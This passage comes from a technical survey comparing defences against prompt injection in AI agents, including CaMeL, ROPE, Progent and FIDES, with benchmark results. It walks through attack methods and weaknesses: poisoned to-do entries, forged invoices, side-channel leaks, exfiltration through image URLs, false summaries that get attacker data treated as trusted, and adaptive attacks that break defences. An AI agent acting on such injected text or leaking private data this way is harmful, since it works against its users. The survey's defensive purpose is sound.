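| DRIFT | Has a model plan the steps and judge departures from the plan | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
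| Progent | Checks each action against a policy for the task | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| ROPE | Checks the origin of sensitive values | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written in advance and checks the origin of its values | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The filters again performed much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Its highest attack success rate with any of the five models was 1.8 percent, and all of those successes were in the travel application. Some of them may not be real successes, since *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when an answer merely quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's words.

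CaMeL also reduced task completion the most with four of the five models. Its completion rate was 40 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's with GPT-4o-mini, and about 25 points lower with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Progent and ROPE reduced the rate by at most about 7 points with the three models in the main results, but in some cases by more than 10 with the other two.

These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The attacker in AutoDojo had far fewer resources than Nasr and colleagues used to break trained defences and filters, and the researchers ran each test only once. Four of the six AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent comparison would be valuable. ROPE did not, however, rank first here for either security or completed tasks.

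Other recent tests confirm that CaMeL stops most attacks but can fail many tasks and use many tokens. On a new set of attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent but completed only 27.5 percent of tasks. PromptArmor, which has a model look for malicious text and remove it, let 7.5 percent of the attacks through and completed 90 percent of tasks. *CapLite* (2026) reports that, with small models, CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite, a new system for such models, stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of its tokens, so this kind of protection may come to require fewer tokens.

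### Why vague requests are the hardest

Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves to outside text:

- **Fully specified.** "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" gives the action and all its details.
- **Parameter open.** "Pay the bill in this file" gives the action but leaves the payee and the amount to the file.
- **Action open.** "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to the list.

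Attacks generally succeeded more often when requests left more unspecified. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time on fully specified requests, 31 percent on parameter-open ones and 54 percent on action-open ones. The last figure comes from only four tasks, but a larger set from another benchmark showed the same pattern overall.

A to-do list is hard to protect because an attacker's entry can look exactly like a real one. If the list already contains "Pay the plumber 80 euros", another entry to pay someone else isn't unusual. The user has told the agent to do everything on the list, so the agent has no basis in the user's request for rejecting the extra entry.

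CaMeL has a further problem with such lists, because it has to write its program before it reads them. One task in *The LLMbda Calculus* required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop, with a branch for each tool, that would carry out any instructions in the file. When the policy checks were off, attackers could use this loop to control the agent, although the planner never saw their text. The paper reports that four independently developed systems all perform poorly on the same few cases, and takes this as a sign that information-flow control has reached its limit there.

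Labels can still help if they show who wrote each task. If only the user can edit the list, the software can treat every entry as part of the request. But if colleagues or customers can add entries, someone has to decide which of those people may give the agent orders and what they may order it to do.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo makes planning in advance look easier than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such a change. The agent also has to follow some helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

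CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models tested. No attack succeeded either, but that has little value given that an undefended GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed program. Lack of preparation may also have contributed, since CaMeL needs detailed policies for each new set of tools.

ROPE does much better because it checks values without fixing the order of the steps. In its developers' tests with GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 36.7 percent of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7 percent for an undefended agent, and the attack success rate fell from 49.6 to 0.3 percent. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on the same model and benchmark succeeded 2.9 percent of the time.

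Li and colleagues think training may be the more practical approach. In their tests, the trained model MetaSecAlign completed 55 percent of tasks, while 9 percent of attacks succeeded. But those attacks followed a fixed template, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign with adaptive attacks.

### Controls in current products

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls in commercial coding agents, which mostly limit the actions an agent can take. OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with tool permissions, and Claude Code has permission rules and asks the user to approve some actions. These controls can contain an agent that has read malicious text, but they do not help when a permitted action includes the wrong data, as with the forged invoice.

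Adding more defences does not necessarily make an agent safer. Chen and colleagues tested 65 single defences and combinations, none of which tracked the origin of data in the way CaMeL does. One combination of four defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 5 percent of its tasks, compared with 80 percent without any defence. The defences interfered with one another; for example, one defence reworded text that another needed unchanged. With a combination of two defences, the agent completed 77.5 percent of its tasks, and 0.4 percent of fixed attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded 8 percent of the time against each of these combinations.

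### When the labels are wrong

Every guarantee in this section depends on correct labels. All these systems trust the user's request, but people paste text from web pages or emails into their requests. An attacker's instruction in that text then gets the same label as the user's own words. Programmers can also forget to label data, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

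Benchmarks can hide the difficulty of deciding which data to mark as untrusted. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a reasonable way to test whether the policies work, but a company doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

Even carefully chosen labels can mark data as trusted when an outsider controls it. The FIDES tests treated the amounts in a list of bank transactions as trusted. When a user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction, the agent changed it after noticing a large amount. If such a list includes incoming payments, anyone who sends the user money chooses one of the amounts and could use it to influence the agent.

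An accurate label can also mislead. If a criminal breaks into a supplier's email and sends a new account number from it, the mail system will correctly verify the address. ROPE would accept the number if the user had told the agent to follow that supplier's email.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it to anyone. Suppose a user writes, "If the letter from my doctor mentions surgery, look up the visiting hours on the hospital's website." The web address contains nothing private, so the labels allow the visit. But the agent visits the page only if the letter mentions surgery, so whoever runs the website could learn something about the letter. One such choice reveals one yes-or-no answer, and ten can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities.

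This is a side channel, a way for information to leak through a system's behaviour instead of its messages. CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system. Costa and colleagues' secrecy proof for FIDES covers data the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the sequence or timing of its actions. To close this gap, an agent that had read anything private would essentially have to stop using any tool whose effects outsiders can see, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive to be practical.

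### Harm done through text alone

All these systems check actions, but a false sentence can do harm without any action by the agent. A user may ask for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. The quarantined model may follow it, and FIDES will deliver the empty result because the user asked for a summary. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if an agent has to send today's schedule to the user's boss, text planted in the calendar cannot change the recipient but can change the message however the attacker likes.

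A stricter policy could require every message to contain only trusted content, but then the agent could not summarise emails from outsiders. Ma and colleagues do not intend ROPE to prevent misleading replies, and Costa and colleagues do not count an attack as successful if it changes only text.

Fixed rules can stop some of this harm. If a reply includes an image whose web address contains the user's private data, displaying the image sends that data to the attacker's server. Willison therefore recommends that assistants display links and images only from approved addresses. A reply can still persuade the user to copy a scrambled block of text into a stranger's website, in one of his examples by promising a funny picture of a monkey.

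A false summary can cause an attacker's data to be treated as trusted despite the labels. Suppose an email makes the quarantined model write a summary that gives the attacker's account number as a supplier's new one. The user believes the summary and types, "Pay the supplier 400 euros at this account." The number is then part of the user's request, so CaMeL and ROPE both treat it as trusted.
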